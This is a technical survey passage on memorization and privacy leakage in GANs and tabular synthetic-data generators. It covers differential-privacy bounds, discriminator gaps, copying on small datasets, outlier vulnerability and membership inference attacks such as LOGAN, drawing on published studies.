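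Because the generator's access to the data is indirect, only the discriminator's answers need protection in this proof. Indirect access doesn't protect anyone by itself. If an ordinary discriminator replaces the private one, the proof fails, even though the generator's access is just as indirect. The theorem also concerns what is possible in principle, because it assumes unlimited computing power and doesn't analyse training by gradients.

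Bousquet and colleagues also proved that whenever private synthesis is possible for a collection of tests, a generator can win the game for that collection. They left open whether the reverse is true. Even if it is, some private algorithm would exist for those tests, but a particular generator that won against an ordinary discriminator could still have memorized the data.

### The guarantee an ordinary GAN does have

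Lin, Sekar and Fanti proved the weak guarantee for an ordinary GAN's samples in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*. They argue that replacing one of $m$ training records changes any discriminator's average score by at most $2\Delta/m$, where $\Delta$ is the largest absolute score. If training always produces a generator that matches its data closely, the generators from two neighbouring datasets must therefore be close to each other.

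The proof needs several assumptions:

- The discriminators are rich enough to express the difference between any two generators. This holds, for example, if the generators are invertible networks and the discriminators have two more layers.
- The scores have a limit $\Delta$, and for every available discriminator its negative is available too.
- The discriminator's weights stay in a fixed range, and its scores change smoothly with them.
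- The remaining errors are negligible. The generator can represent the real distribution, training finds nearly the best generator, and it uses enough samples.

For $n$ released synthetic records, the guarantee then holds for any $\varepsilon$ with $\delta$ just above

$$\frac{2\Delta\,\Gamma}{\varepsilon\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})} \cdot \frac{n}{m}$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how complicated the differences between generators are, and equals 1 for the invertible networks.

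The table assumes $\Delta = \Gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a training set of 10,000 patients. It compares the GAN's $\delta$ with the $\delta$ for a hospital that publishes $n$ real records picked at random. Lin and colleagues note that publishing records this way is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = n/m$.

| Records released | $\delta$ for the GAN | $\delta$ for publishing real records |
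|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | above 1 (no guarantee) | 1 |

The guarantee for 100 synthetic records is about three times weaker than the guarantee for publishing 100 patients' real records. In the hospital's case, a $\delta$ of 0.01 means that each patient has a 1% chance of being fully exposed and that 100 patients certainly will be. Reducing the GAN's $\delta$ for 100 records to $1/m$, the usual upper limit, would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 200, which gives no meaningful protection.

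The formula is an upper limit, so a real GAN may leak far less. But the formula shows that the proof doesn't distinguish a GAN from a procedure that publishes real records.

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on membership inference for an attacker who can draw unlimited synthetic records. The gap between the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of training records, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many records. A limit of 0.1 would still allow an attack to find 10.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The result also requires an assumption about how likely training is to produce each possible generator, and Lin and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

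### Measuring the two networks separately

Theory does not rule out copying, so researchers have to measure how often it happens. They can measure memorization in the discriminator or in the generator, and the results can differ widely.

The discriminator gap is the difference between the discriminator's average scores on training records and on unseen real records:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}[D(x)]$$

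Some membership inference attacks directly use the gap between the discriminator's average scores for training records and for unseen real ones. The size of this gap depends on the scale of the scores, so *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) divides it by the difference between the averages for training and synthetic records. If the averages are 2 for training records, 0.5 for unseen ones and −1 for synthetic ones, the ratio is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A ratio of 0 means no overfitting, and a ratio of 1 means the discriminator scores unseen real records as low as synthetic ones.

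For the generator, a common measure is the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, use the probability that this distance is at most some threshold $\alpha$:

$$P_\alpha = \Pr\left[\min_{x \in \text{training}} \lVert G(z) - x \rVert \le \alpha\right]$$

One can allow for coincidental matches by subtracting the same probability for an equally large set of unseen real records. Memorization is harder to diagnose in a generator than in a classifier, where a held-out test set usually reveals it directly, according to *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022), which proposes a training method that rejects near-copies.

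### From a memorized record to a copy

A discriminator that has memorized a record can push the generator towards copying it. Suppose again that the discriminator's score has a bell-shaped bump around a training record, with height 1 and standard deviation 1, and that each update moves a synthetic record uphill by half the slope. A synthetic record that starts at distance 2 is at distance 0.06 after ten updates, which makes it a near-copy. One that starts at distance 5 would need more than 20,000 updates to get that close.

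If unseen real records lie at distance 2 from the training record, making the bump ten times narrower raises the discriminator gap from 0.86 to 1.00, because the bump no longer raises their scores. But the slope at distance 2 is now practically zero, so the synthetic record doesn't move. The discriminator has memorized the training record more precisely, yet the generator learns nothing from it. The gap depends on scores at real records, while the generator receives slopes at synthetic records, so the size of the gap doesn't determine how much the generator learns.

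A real generator can't move one synthetic record at a time, because all of them depend on the same weights. The discriminator's pull toward a training record also weakens as near-copies accumulate around it, because the discriminator learns to give that region lower scores.

A small gap between the discriminator's scores on training records and on unseen records doesn't prove that the generator is safe. If the generator reproduced the training set perfectly, the best discriminator for the original GAN objective would score every training record and every copy at one half. The objective would not determine the scores of unseen records, so the gap could be large, small or zero.

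*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN, the largest GAN of its time. BigGAN's discriminators recognized more than 98% of their training photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, as real. They recognized only 50–55% of ImageNet's validation photographs, which they had not seen, as real, which is no better than guessing. The gap appeared with every regularization method tested.

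They then tested whether the generator had also memorized photographs. They compared its output with the nearest training images, measured both by pixels and by the features that two image classifiers extract, and the images looked clearly different. The generator could also blend smoothly between very different images. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying. But people judged the examples by eye, so the check could miss rare copies, and it can't detect a subtler leak.

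Brock and colleagues also describe an effect that limits how much a memorized record keeps changing the discriminator. With the original GAN loss, and with the hinge loss that BigGAN uses, a record that the discriminator scores confidently and correctly produces almost no gradient. The record's own term in the recursion for its influence then shrinks towards zero, although its earlier effects remain in the weights. With a Wasserstein loss, the gradient does not shrink in this way.

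More data might have reduced the gap. The researchers also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from the JFT-300M dataset, and training was much more stable. But they did not report the discriminator's accuracy on unseen images for that run, as *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, a forum discussion of the paper, notes.

A large gap can also occur when the output resembles nothing in the training set. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of 70,000 face photographs. Image quality began to decline earlier when they used fewer photographs. As it declined, the discriminator's scores for unseen photographs drifted towards its scores for synthetic ones. Its gradients became very simple because it responded to only a handful of features, which allowed the generator to produce nonsensical images. The researchers call such a discriminator's feedback "meaningless".

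### How many latent vectors copying takes

A generator that copies training records must do so for almost every latent vector it might receive, including those it never received in training. *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, 2018) studies how hard this is. It assumes that the generator already outputs a copy of some training record for every latent vector used so far, and examines what the generator outputs for a new one.

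The first theorem shows that the standard method of proof (uniform convergence) cannot guarantee copying on nearly all new latent vectors unless the number of latent vectors used in training grows at least in proportion to the number of training records. The second shows that as the generator learns during training to turn more latent vectors into copies, it must also produce copies for a larger share of new ones. Both theorems hold only under technical conditions on the generator.

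The theorems start from a generator that already copies, so they don't show that the discriminator's feedback leads to copying. They show that no guarantee of this type is available after fewer latent vectors, but they don't rule out copying in that case.

The researchers also ran a toy experiment with a training set of seven regularly arranged points. They fixed a set of latent vectors and trained a GAN until each vector produced one of the seven points. Then they tried new latent vectors. When the fixed set was small, the new vectors produced a single blob that covered all the points. A larger set gave a ring. The generator did not output just the seven points until the fixed set had about 50,000 vectors.

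That is about 7,000 latent vectors per point. Nagarajan and colleagues round this to 5,000 and suggest that memorizing 50,000 records would take on the order of 100 million latent vectors.

Numbers like these occur in ordinary training. BigGAN's main model trained for about 165,000 rounds with batches of 2,048, which comes to some 340 million latent vectors, or only about 260 for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. In the StyleGAN2 experiments, training lasted for up to 25 million images. If the generator used as many latent vectors, a training set of 2,000 faces would get 12,500 per face, more than in the toy. The rate surely differs between a toy network and an image generator, so this comparison only suggests that small datasets are the ones at risk.

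### Small datasets

Feng and colleagues tested whether indirect access prevents copying. Using the usual training procedure, they trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images from three collections (celebrity faces, flowers and bedrooms). They then produced 1,024 images with each trained generator and counted how many were nearly identical to an image in its training set.

The generators produced almost exact copies of training images when trained on the smallest subsets, and copied less as the subsets grew. Feng and colleagues measured distance pixel by pixel, which may miss copies with slightly different colours or position, so they may have undercounted the copying. They did not include a comparison with unseen images, but near-exact copies of photographs from a set of a few hundred are unlikely to be a coincidence.

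The copies could also look good. In three of the six combinations of model and image collection, human raters gave high marks to images from generators trained on the smallest subsets, lower marks for medium-sized ones and higher marks again for large ones. A generator that produces convincing images from very little data may therefore be copying its training images.

The paper describes copying as declining exponentially with both the size and the complexity of the dataset. The fitted formula is exponential in complexity but follows a power law in size, because the researchers model complexity as growing with the logarithm of size. Each doubling of the dataset therefore reduces copying by the same factor, which is a slower decline than an exponential one.

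The formula fits the results closely, but some of the fits are based on few data points. StyleGAN2 has results for only three subset sizes each on the faces and the flowers, and almost any smooth declining curve can come close to three points. *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), the supplement to the paper, gives handwritten digits as an example of a limitation of the work. The formula is not a reliable way to calculate a safe dataset size, especially for tables of personal data, which Feng and colleagues didn't test.

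Small datasets don't always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) describes a test with three generators and three discriminators on 1,024-dimensional artificial data, in which smaller training sets led to output further from the training set. This resembles the StyleGAN2 runs in which too little data ruined the feedback. The number of records alone doesn't determine whether training on a small dataset ends in copies or in poor output.

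### Searching for a training record in the generator

Nearest-neighbour counts start from synthetic records, so they can miss a copy that the generator produces only rarely. Webster, Rabin and colleagues, in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019), start from a real image $y$ instead and search for the latent vector that reproduces it best:

$$z^*(y) = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - y \rVert^2$$

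The remaining distance is the recovery error. If the generator has memorized its training images, the error should be lower for them than for unseen images. The researchers compare the two median errors:

$$\text{recovery gap} = \frac{\text{median error on unseen images} - \text{median error on training images}}{\text{median error on unseen images}}$$

They tested three GANs (DCGAN, a progressively grown GAN and one with a gradient penalty) and two kinds of generator whose loss compares output directly with real images. In the first, GLO, each training image has a fixed latent vector, and the generator learns to turn that vector into the image. The second, AEGAN, combines a GAN with an autoencoder. All results below are for faces.

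| Recovery gap by number of training images | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 18% | 4% |
| AEGAN | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| The three GANs | – | – | – | 1–2% |

At 26,000 images, none of the differences was statistically significant. Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in the other generators.

The table doesn't show that indirect access prevented copying. The researchers tested pure GANs only with large training sets, because they couldn't get good images from them with small ones. Generators with direct access also passed the test when trained on the same 26,000 faces. A fair comparison would need pure GANs trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images, the range in which Feng and colleagues later found copying.

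The median error also has the AUC's weakness, since it would hardly change if a generator had memorized 20 of its 26,000 training images.

### Copies with some freedom

Pixel distances miss another kind of copying, in which a generator reproduces a person's face but changes the background. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes copies by their local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an image can change slightly and stay realistic, such as by turning the head or dimming the light.

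A generator's local dimension is the number of independent ways its output changes when the latent vector changes slightly. If this number is zero at a training image, all nearby latent vectors produce an exact copy of that image. If it is one, the generator might be able to vary only the colour of the background. In general, memorization means that the generator's local dimension at an image is too low.

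Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes:

- **Overfitting.** The generator's dimension is lower than that of the real data. More training data or a better model can help.
- **The data themselves.** The generator matches the data correctly, but the data allow little variation at that point. Duplicates are the clearest case, since many identical records give the real distribution a dimension of zero there. Improving the model doesn't help, but removing the duplicates does.

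They tested the idea on StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They generated 50,000 images, found the closest training image for each and sorted the suspicious pairs by hand. They found exact copies, even though the training set was not tiny. The generator's dimension was generally lower at memorized images, but it can't identify copies reliably because plain images with simple backgrounds also have a low dimension.

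The exact copies seemed to come mostly from the data, since the matching training images also had unusually low dimensions. The tests above compare training and unseen records to find overfitting, but Ross and colleagues point out that comparing likelihoods this way can't detect memorization caused by the data.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this memorization. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) doesn't count it as undesirable where the real data vary little, but doesn't extend this exception to duplicates.

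Duplicate records can cause a leave-one-out comparison to miss a privacy risk. Suppose a hospital's training data contain one patient's record 50 times by mistake. A generator that often reproduces this patient has learned its training data correctly, and deleting one of the 50 records would change very little, so the comparison would suggest that the patient is safe. Measuring what the patient's data contribute requires removing all 50.

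## Why outliers can be more exposed, and when they are not

Deleting one of 50 identical records changes a generator very little. But no other training record resembles an outlier, so anything the discriminator learns about the region around it comes from one person. Attackers often find such people more easily. However, unusual records aren't always exposed, and attackers can also find some people whose records look ordinary.

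### Rare, distant, influential and vulnerable

Discussions of outliers tend to mix up four properties:

- A rare record has a value that few others share, such as an uncommon country of birth.
- A distant record lies far from its nearest neighbours by some stated measure. This is what "outlier" means here.
- An influential record makes a large difference to the trained weights.
- A vulnerable record is one whose membership a particular attacker, with particular access, can detect.

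Any two of these can come apart.

| A record can be | Example |
|---|---|
| rare but not distant | One person in a table comes from a certain country, but matches several others in the remaining 14 columns. |
| rare but not influential | The discriminator ignores the country column, so this person affects training no more than anyone else. |
| rare but not vulnerable | The discriminator picks up the country, but the generator never produces it and the rest of its output stays the same. |
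| vulnerable but not distant | The country does appear in the synthetic data, and only this person could have put it there. |
| distant but not influential | In the toy GAN, nine records lie at 5 or −5 and one lies at 0. The record at 0 is on its own, but adds nothing to $w$. |
| influential but not vulnerable | One patient's huge bill raises the average bill in the synthetic data, but many patients outside the training data have equally huge bills, and the attacker can't tell whose it was. |

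### An outlier in the toy GAN

The toy GAN with two weights shows why people expect outliers to be exposed. If a record at $x = 50$ replaces the one at $x = 1$ in the first batch of ten, it adds $0.1 \times 50/10 = 0.5$ to the critic's weight $w$ at the first update. At the second, the generator adds a tenth of that, 0.05, to its own weight $\theta$. Removing the record at $x = 50$ therefore lowers both weights by fifty times as much as removing the one at $x = 1$ would.

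If the record appears in every batch, the final difference in $\theta$ is 5. Random latent vectors change $\theta$ by only about 0.075 from run to run, so an attacker who knows the other nine records would almost never guess wrong.

This critic is linear, so a record's pull on $w$ grows in proportion to its size and never levels off. A discriminator that outputs a probability behaves differently. Take the simplest one:

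$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx + b)}}$$

For a real record, the discriminator increases $\log D(x)$. The gradient of that term is $(1 - D(x))\,x$ for $w$ and $1 - D(x)$ for $b$. When the discriminator confidently recognizes a record as real, the factor $1 - D(x)$ is close to zero, so the record has almost no gradient, as Brock and colleagues described.

| Record | Score $D(x)$ | Gradient for $w$ | Gradient for $b$ |
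|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier at 50, start of training | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Outlier at 50, later | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Outlier at 50, later still | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary record at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An outlier at 50 with a score of 0.99 and an ordinary record at 1 with a score of 0.5 produce equally large gradients for $w$, but the ordinary record's gradient for $b$ is fifty times as large. A discriminator with $w \approx 0.094$ and $b \approx -0.094$ gives both scores. If the outlier's score rises to 0.999 while the ordinary record's stays at 0.5, the ordinary record's gradient for $w$ is ten times the outlier's.

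The outlier still had a large effect at the start, when its gradient was 25. Later updates determine whether any of that effect survives to the end of training, as the influence recursion describes. If the discriminator instead mistakes the outlier for a synthetic record and scores it 0.01, the gradient for $w$ is 49.5. Influence therefore depends on the loss function and how well the discriminator already recognizes the record, as well as on distance.

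### Outliers that the generator never produces

GANs sometimes leave whole regions of the data out of their output, a failure known as mode dropping. This can protect an outlier in one of those regions. If the generator produces no records near the outlier, it can't release a near-copy of it, and a local bump in the discriminator's score there has almost no effect on the generator.

But a GAN can leak information about an outlier without generating a near-copy of it. Suppose that nine of the toy GAN's ten records average 0 and the tenth is at 50. With standard normal noise, the synthetic records cluster around 5 and practically never come within 40 of the outlier, so a search for near-copies would find none. Yet without the outlier they would cluster around 0, and anyone who knew roughly where the other nine records lay could see the difference. Mode dropping prevents this kind of leak only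 if the outlier changes the discriminator's output just for nearby inputs. The effect may spread further in a network that uses the same weights for every input.

### Testing outliers in hospital and census data

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested whether real outliers are easier to detect. They used the Adult table, from the 1994 US census, and a file of Texas hospital stays. Two of the five generators they tested were GANs: CTGAN, and PATE-GAN, which is designed to be differentially private. The other three were IndHist, which samples each column separately; BayNet, a network of conditional probabilities; and PrivBayes, a differentially private version of BayNet.

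The targets were ten people from each table, five chosen at random and five outliers chosen by hand. Each outlier had either a rare category or a number beyond the column's 95% quantile. In the Texas data, the outliers were two patients with very high total charges, one with high non-covered charges, and two with an unusually high mortality risk and severity of illness.

For each target they repeatedly played a membership game:

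1. The challenger draws 999 records and adds either the target or a random other person.
2. The challenger trains a generator on the 1,000 records and releases 1,000 synthetic ones. The attacker never gets the generator.
3. The attacker has 10,000 reference records and knows the training method. Beforehand, the attacker has trained similar generators with and without the target, and a classifier to tell their outputs apart.

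The classifier uses a summary of the whole synthetic table rather than individual records. The summary can be simple statistics such as averages, a histogram of each column, or the correlations between columns.

Stadler and colleagues report the result as privacy gain, which is one minus the attacker's advantage. A gain of 1 means the synthetic data didn't help the attacker at all, and a gain of 0 means the attacker did as well as with the real data.

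With CTGAN, the random targets had gains close to 1. Three of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 when the attacker used simple statistics, so the attacker was right more than 85% of the time. One outlier had a gain below 0.005, so the attacker was almost never wrong. PATE-GAN, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, should have protected everybody, but the original software did not reliably do so because it took value ranges and categories from the private data. After a correction, most outliers had the guaranteed protection.

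The same three Texas outliers were harder to find with IndHist, with gains of up to 0.77. On Adult, IndHist's lowest gain was 0.64 against attacks using simple statistics and below 0.32 against attacks using correlations, and a different person was the most exposed. A record's vulnerability therefore depends on the generator and on the statistics the attacker examines.

The study is best known for concluding that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymization. The comparison behind that conclusion used only BayNet and PrivBayes, which are not GANs. Traditional anonymization (grouping categories, deleting rows with rare values and capping large numbers) left three Texas outliers with gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. BayNet raised all three gains to at least 0.48 against the attack using simple statistics, but lowered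 another outlier's gain from 1.0 to 0.62 against the attack using correlations. A classifier trained on BayNet's output was also less accurate (68.0%) than one trained on the anonymized data (70.5%).

The CTGAN results refute the claim that a GAN's output is automatically private. They are weaker evidence that the discriminator's feedback leaks information about outliers, because the experiment doesn't separate that route from another one. CTGAN fits its scaling of each numerical column to the real data before training starts, so an extreme hospital bill could affect the output without passing through the discriminator.

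### The dispute over missing outliers

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, dispute these findings, mainly on the grounds that the attacker's task was too easy. The target was an extreme outlier. When the target was left out of the training data, a random person took the place, and according to Sarmin and colleagues the small samples contained no other outliers. The attacker therefore only had to detect whether the data contained an outlier, without working out whose record it was.

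To show this, they used BayNet and replaced the absent target with a different outlier. The attacker often mistook this outlier for the target, which raised both false accusations and the measured privacy gain.

The objection has some force, but the samples can't literally have had no outliers. Under the 95% quantile rule, a random sample of 1,000 patients should contain about 50 with charges beyond the threshold. The samples may have lacked anyone as extreme as the targets. Sarmin and colleagues base their claim on the samples' averages, which they consider unrepresentative. For accommodation charges, though, the sample averages reported by Stadler and colleagues, between 9,000 and 11,000 dollars, are close to the whole-file average of 10,049 dollars given in the reply itself.

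The new test also favoured the defender, because Sarmin and colleagues left the attacker's training unchanged and the classifier had never been trained to distinguish one outlier from another. A better-prepared attacker might have learned to do so, at least when the two outliers differed in other columns.

They then reran the game with four generators, including PATE-GAN but not CTGAN. The attack couldn't identify any of the five Texas outliers, even at a precision of 60%, where only six in ten guesses need to be correct. But this time they had capped every large value at the 95% quantile before training. The result suggests that this sensible precaution works, but it doesn't show what happens to outliers whose extreme values stay in the data.

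Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which only one dataset contains an extreme outlier. The reply is therefore wrong to blame the game for PATE-GAN's apparent breach of its guarantee on the grounds that data with and without such an outlier have different distributions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.11, or 0.22 if swapping one person for another counts as two changes, but Stadler and colleagues measured advantages above 0.9. Sarmin and colleagues themselves report an advantage of 0.52 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in a separate attack on classifiers trained with PATE-GAN's output. Either the guarantee failed there too, or that attack measured something besides membership.

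Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the attacker knows. If adding one patient visibly changes the output while everyone else's records stay the same, that is a leak by the definition used here. But an insurer who doesn't know who else was in the data may be unable to tell which of several patients with enormous bills caused the change.

### A unique country of birth

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest case of an exposed record in a GAN's output. They attacked CTGAN and two simpler generators on three datasets, choosing the 100 records farthest from their neighbours in each of the nine combinations. The most exposed record was a person in the Adult dataset, whom the attack on CTGAN detected with an AUC of 0.94.

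The record belonged to the only person in the dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when CTGAN trained on the record, and in none when it trained without it. An attacker who checked only for the country would have a true-positive rate of 92% with no false positives. This gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the trained attack.

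The synthetic records with this country weren't the closest to the real person. The distance measure counted all 15 columns equally, and country of birth is only one of them. All the synthetic datasets in this test passed standard checks meant to catch data that is too similar to the training data.

Both sides of the dispute about outliers could cite this case. One person's presence clearly changed the output. But the Adult dataset is only a sample, and many people living in the United States in 1994 had been born in the Netherlands. An attacker who saw that country in the output would learn that one of them was in the data, but would need more information to identify that person.

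The discriminator's feedback may not explain this leak either. CTGAN normally takes its list of possible countries from the training table, so without this person the generator would have had no way to output the country, whatever feedback it received. CTGAN also trains on rare categories more often than they occur in the data, which makes the generator less likely to drop them but probably makes people with rare values easier to find.

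### Finding vulnerable records in advance

Attacking everyone in a dataset takes a lot of computing. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) needed 1.5 to 6 hours per person, because each attack requires thousands of generators. Attacking 1,000 people could take 250 days, so they looked for a faster way to predict who is vulnerable.

Their score is a record's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = 5$:

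$$\text{score} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k}{k}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the closest other record, $d_2$ the distance to the next closest, and so on. Each distance is one minus a weighted average of two cosine similarities, one for the categorical columns and one for the numerical ones. Two records that match in 14 of Adult's 15 columns and differ in one categorical column are only $1/15 \approx 0.07$ apart, so a unique country value alone barely raises a record's score.

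Meeus and colleagues chose ten people by this score and ten by each of three other methods, then ran the same attack on all of them. They used the Adult dataset and a sample of the 2011 UK census. The table shows the average AUC for BayNet and for Synthpop, a generator that builds each record column by column with decision trees.

| How they chose the ten people | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
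|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood, treating columns as independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Distance predicted vulnerability better than rarity did, probably because it also captures unusual combinations of common values. Other values of $k$ and ordinary straight-line distance gave similar results on Adult with Synthpop. The similar results with straight-line distance are reassuring because cosine similarity compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. Under cosine similarity, two people count as identical in the numerical columns if all of one person's scaled values are double the other's. With a single numerical column, the toy record at 50 wouldn't count as an outlier.

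None of the generators in that study was a GAN, and Meeus and colleagues suggest that GANs may need their own score. *Synthetic Tabular Data at the Intersection of AI and Privacy*, a doctoral thesis by Plasencia Palacios, replaces plain distance with a learned one. It trains a network to represent each record as a list of numbers, then looks for outliers among those lists. This made one type of attack more sensitive.

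Selecting the records most distant from the others misses many vulnerable people. Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records in a sample of the Adult dataset, with BayNet as the generator. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. The 100 most distant records included a larger share of vulnerable people than a random selection would, but a significant number were outside that group.

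Among the CTGAN attacks covered here, the only one that targeted every record found hardly any pattern in which records were more exposed. In her master's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, Niederhametner (2023) attacked four generators trained on four small medical datasets. The AUC for CTGAN was between 0.47 and 0.53. She then ran 80 statistical tests comparing the risk of outliers with that of other records, using several definitions of an outlier. Only four tests showed a significantly higher risk for outliers, all for CTGAN on thyroid patients. At the 5% level, 80 tests would produce about four such results by chance.

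This is weak evidence that outliers are safe. For each person, Niederhametner trained one generator with that person's record and one without it, then drew many synthetic datasets from each. Two training runs also differ by chance, so the attack may have learned mostly random differences between those two runs. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 generators per person, which makes it much easier to separate a record's effect from chance.

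### Scoring memorization one record at a time

Instead of attacking a record, a researcher can ask how much more likely the model is to produce it because it was in the training data. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define a leave-one-out memorization score:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid \text{all records}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{all records except } x_i)$$

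Both probabilities are averages over the randomness of training. A score of 0 means including the record in training did not change its probability, and a score of 10 means including it made the record about 22,000 times as likely.

Retraining for every record would take too long, so the data was split into ten parts and ten models were trained, each without one of the parts. This was repeated ten times with new splits. Each record's score compares the models trained on that record with those trained without it. The score is an approximation because every model is missing a tenth of the data, which may include some of the record's close neighbours.

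The tests used only variational autoencoders, which make it possible to estimate each record's probability. On celebrity faces, images with a low probability were more likely to be highly memorized. But more than half of the highly memorized images (the top 5%) had a probability within the middle 90% of the whole dataset. One handwritten digit had a log probability of about −178 when it was left out of training and −97 when it was included. The second value is about average for that digit, so the image would have seemed typical to anyone looking only at the finished model.

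That digit came from a model with no visible gap between its training and test losses. A model can therefore memorize single records without the usual sign of overfitting.

An ordinary GAN doesn't provide the probability of a given record, so the score can't be calculated directly. One could instead count near-copies of a record with and without it in the training data, but this would take a great many synthetic records if near-copies are rare. The toy GAN is simple enough to have a formula for the probability. The outlier at 50 has a score of about 240, because including it in training moves the synthetic records from around 0 to around 5, slightly closer to it. Neither generator would ever produce the outlier, so a huge score can reflect a tiny increase in a probability that remains practically zero.

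### Why averages miss exposed people

In the earlier comparison of two attacks, Attack A fully exposed 20 people even though its AUC was only 0.51. That AUC is within the range Niederhametner found for CTGAN, so her averages don't rule out a few exposed patients.

Comparing the average risk of outliers with everyone else's can also hide exposed individuals. If an outlier detector flags 100 people and the attacker can identify one of them, the group's average hardly changes. Stadler and colleagues found their exposed patients because they measured each target separately over many training runs. But they tested only five hand-picked outliers per dataset, so their results show that exposed people exist, not how common they are.

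### Removing the outliers

Deleting outliers before training protects the people whose records are removed. In the anonymization test by Stadler and colleagues, the two outliers whom the procedure was likely to delete had privacy gains of at least 0.8. But researchers often want synthetic data to study unusual cases, such as fraud or rare diseases, and deleting those cases defeats that purpose.

Removing the most vulnerable records may also expose other people. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which it made other records more vulnerable, and leave open whether the same happens with synthetic data. One reason to expect it is that deleting records can leave their neighbours more isolated. Suppose six patients with a rare disease are each 0.1 apart and everyone else is 0.6 away. Each patient's average distance to the five nearest neighbours is 0.1. If the hospital deletes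 three of them, each remaining patient has two neighbours at 0.1 and three at 0.6, so the average rises to 0.4 and the remaining patients become outliers.

The rule for deleting records can leak information. If a hospital always removes the ten most distant patients, a new outlier takes one of the ten places and puts another patient back into the training data. The new patient's record never reaches the discriminator, but it still affects the generator by changing which other records are used in training. A limit that doesn't depend on the data avoids this problem. If the toy GAN caps every value at 5, a number fixed in advance, the record at 50 adds 0.05 to $w$ instead of 0.5 and doesn't change anyone else's record.

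## Attacks that use the discriminator or rebuild it

How easily an attacker can find a person's record also depends on which network the attacker can examine. The discriminator is usually the most revealing part of a GAN because it trains directly on the records. Training raises the score it gives each real record, and anyone who has the discriminator can feed it a record and read the score.

The discriminator doesn't always reveal more than the generator. In the toy GAN, the record's effect on the critic faded, and a trace remained only in the generator. But that critic had a single weight, so it couldn't memorize individual records. BigGAN's discriminators classified nearly all their training photographs as real, but only about half of the unseen ones.

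A data holder rarely needs to release the discriminator, since a finished generator works without it. An attacker without the discriminator can try to build a substitute from the generator's output. When several organizations train a model together, they may already share a network that can serve as a discriminator.

### Ranking records by score

In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the discriminator, perhaps from a data breach, and a list of candidate records. The attacker also knows the number of training records, $n$, and proceeds as follows:

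1. Compute the discriminator's score for every candidate.
2. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Label the top $n$ as members.

This requires no training. It works whenever the discriminator gap is large and consistent enough to put members above non-members.

Hayes and colleagues report accuracy, the share of the $n$ records the attacker names that are members. Because $n$ is also the number of members, accuracy equals the true-positive rate. The accuracy of random guessing is the proportion of members among all candidates, which was about 10% in most of the tests rather than 50%.

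The researchers attacked GANs trained on faces from the web (the LFW dataset), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and medical images of retinas. For LFW and CIFAR-10, they picked the training images at random. The table gives their best results against DCGAN.

| | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 13,233 | 60,000 | 88,702 |
| Members | 1,323 | 6,000 | about 17,500 |
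| Random guess | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Attacker has the discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Attacker has only synthetic images | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Attacker has synthetic images and knows 30% of members and of non-members | 60% | 58% | 81% |

The attacker used the discriminator to identify every training face, with no false positives. These faces were a random sample, so only their use in training could have distinguished them as a group from the other faces.

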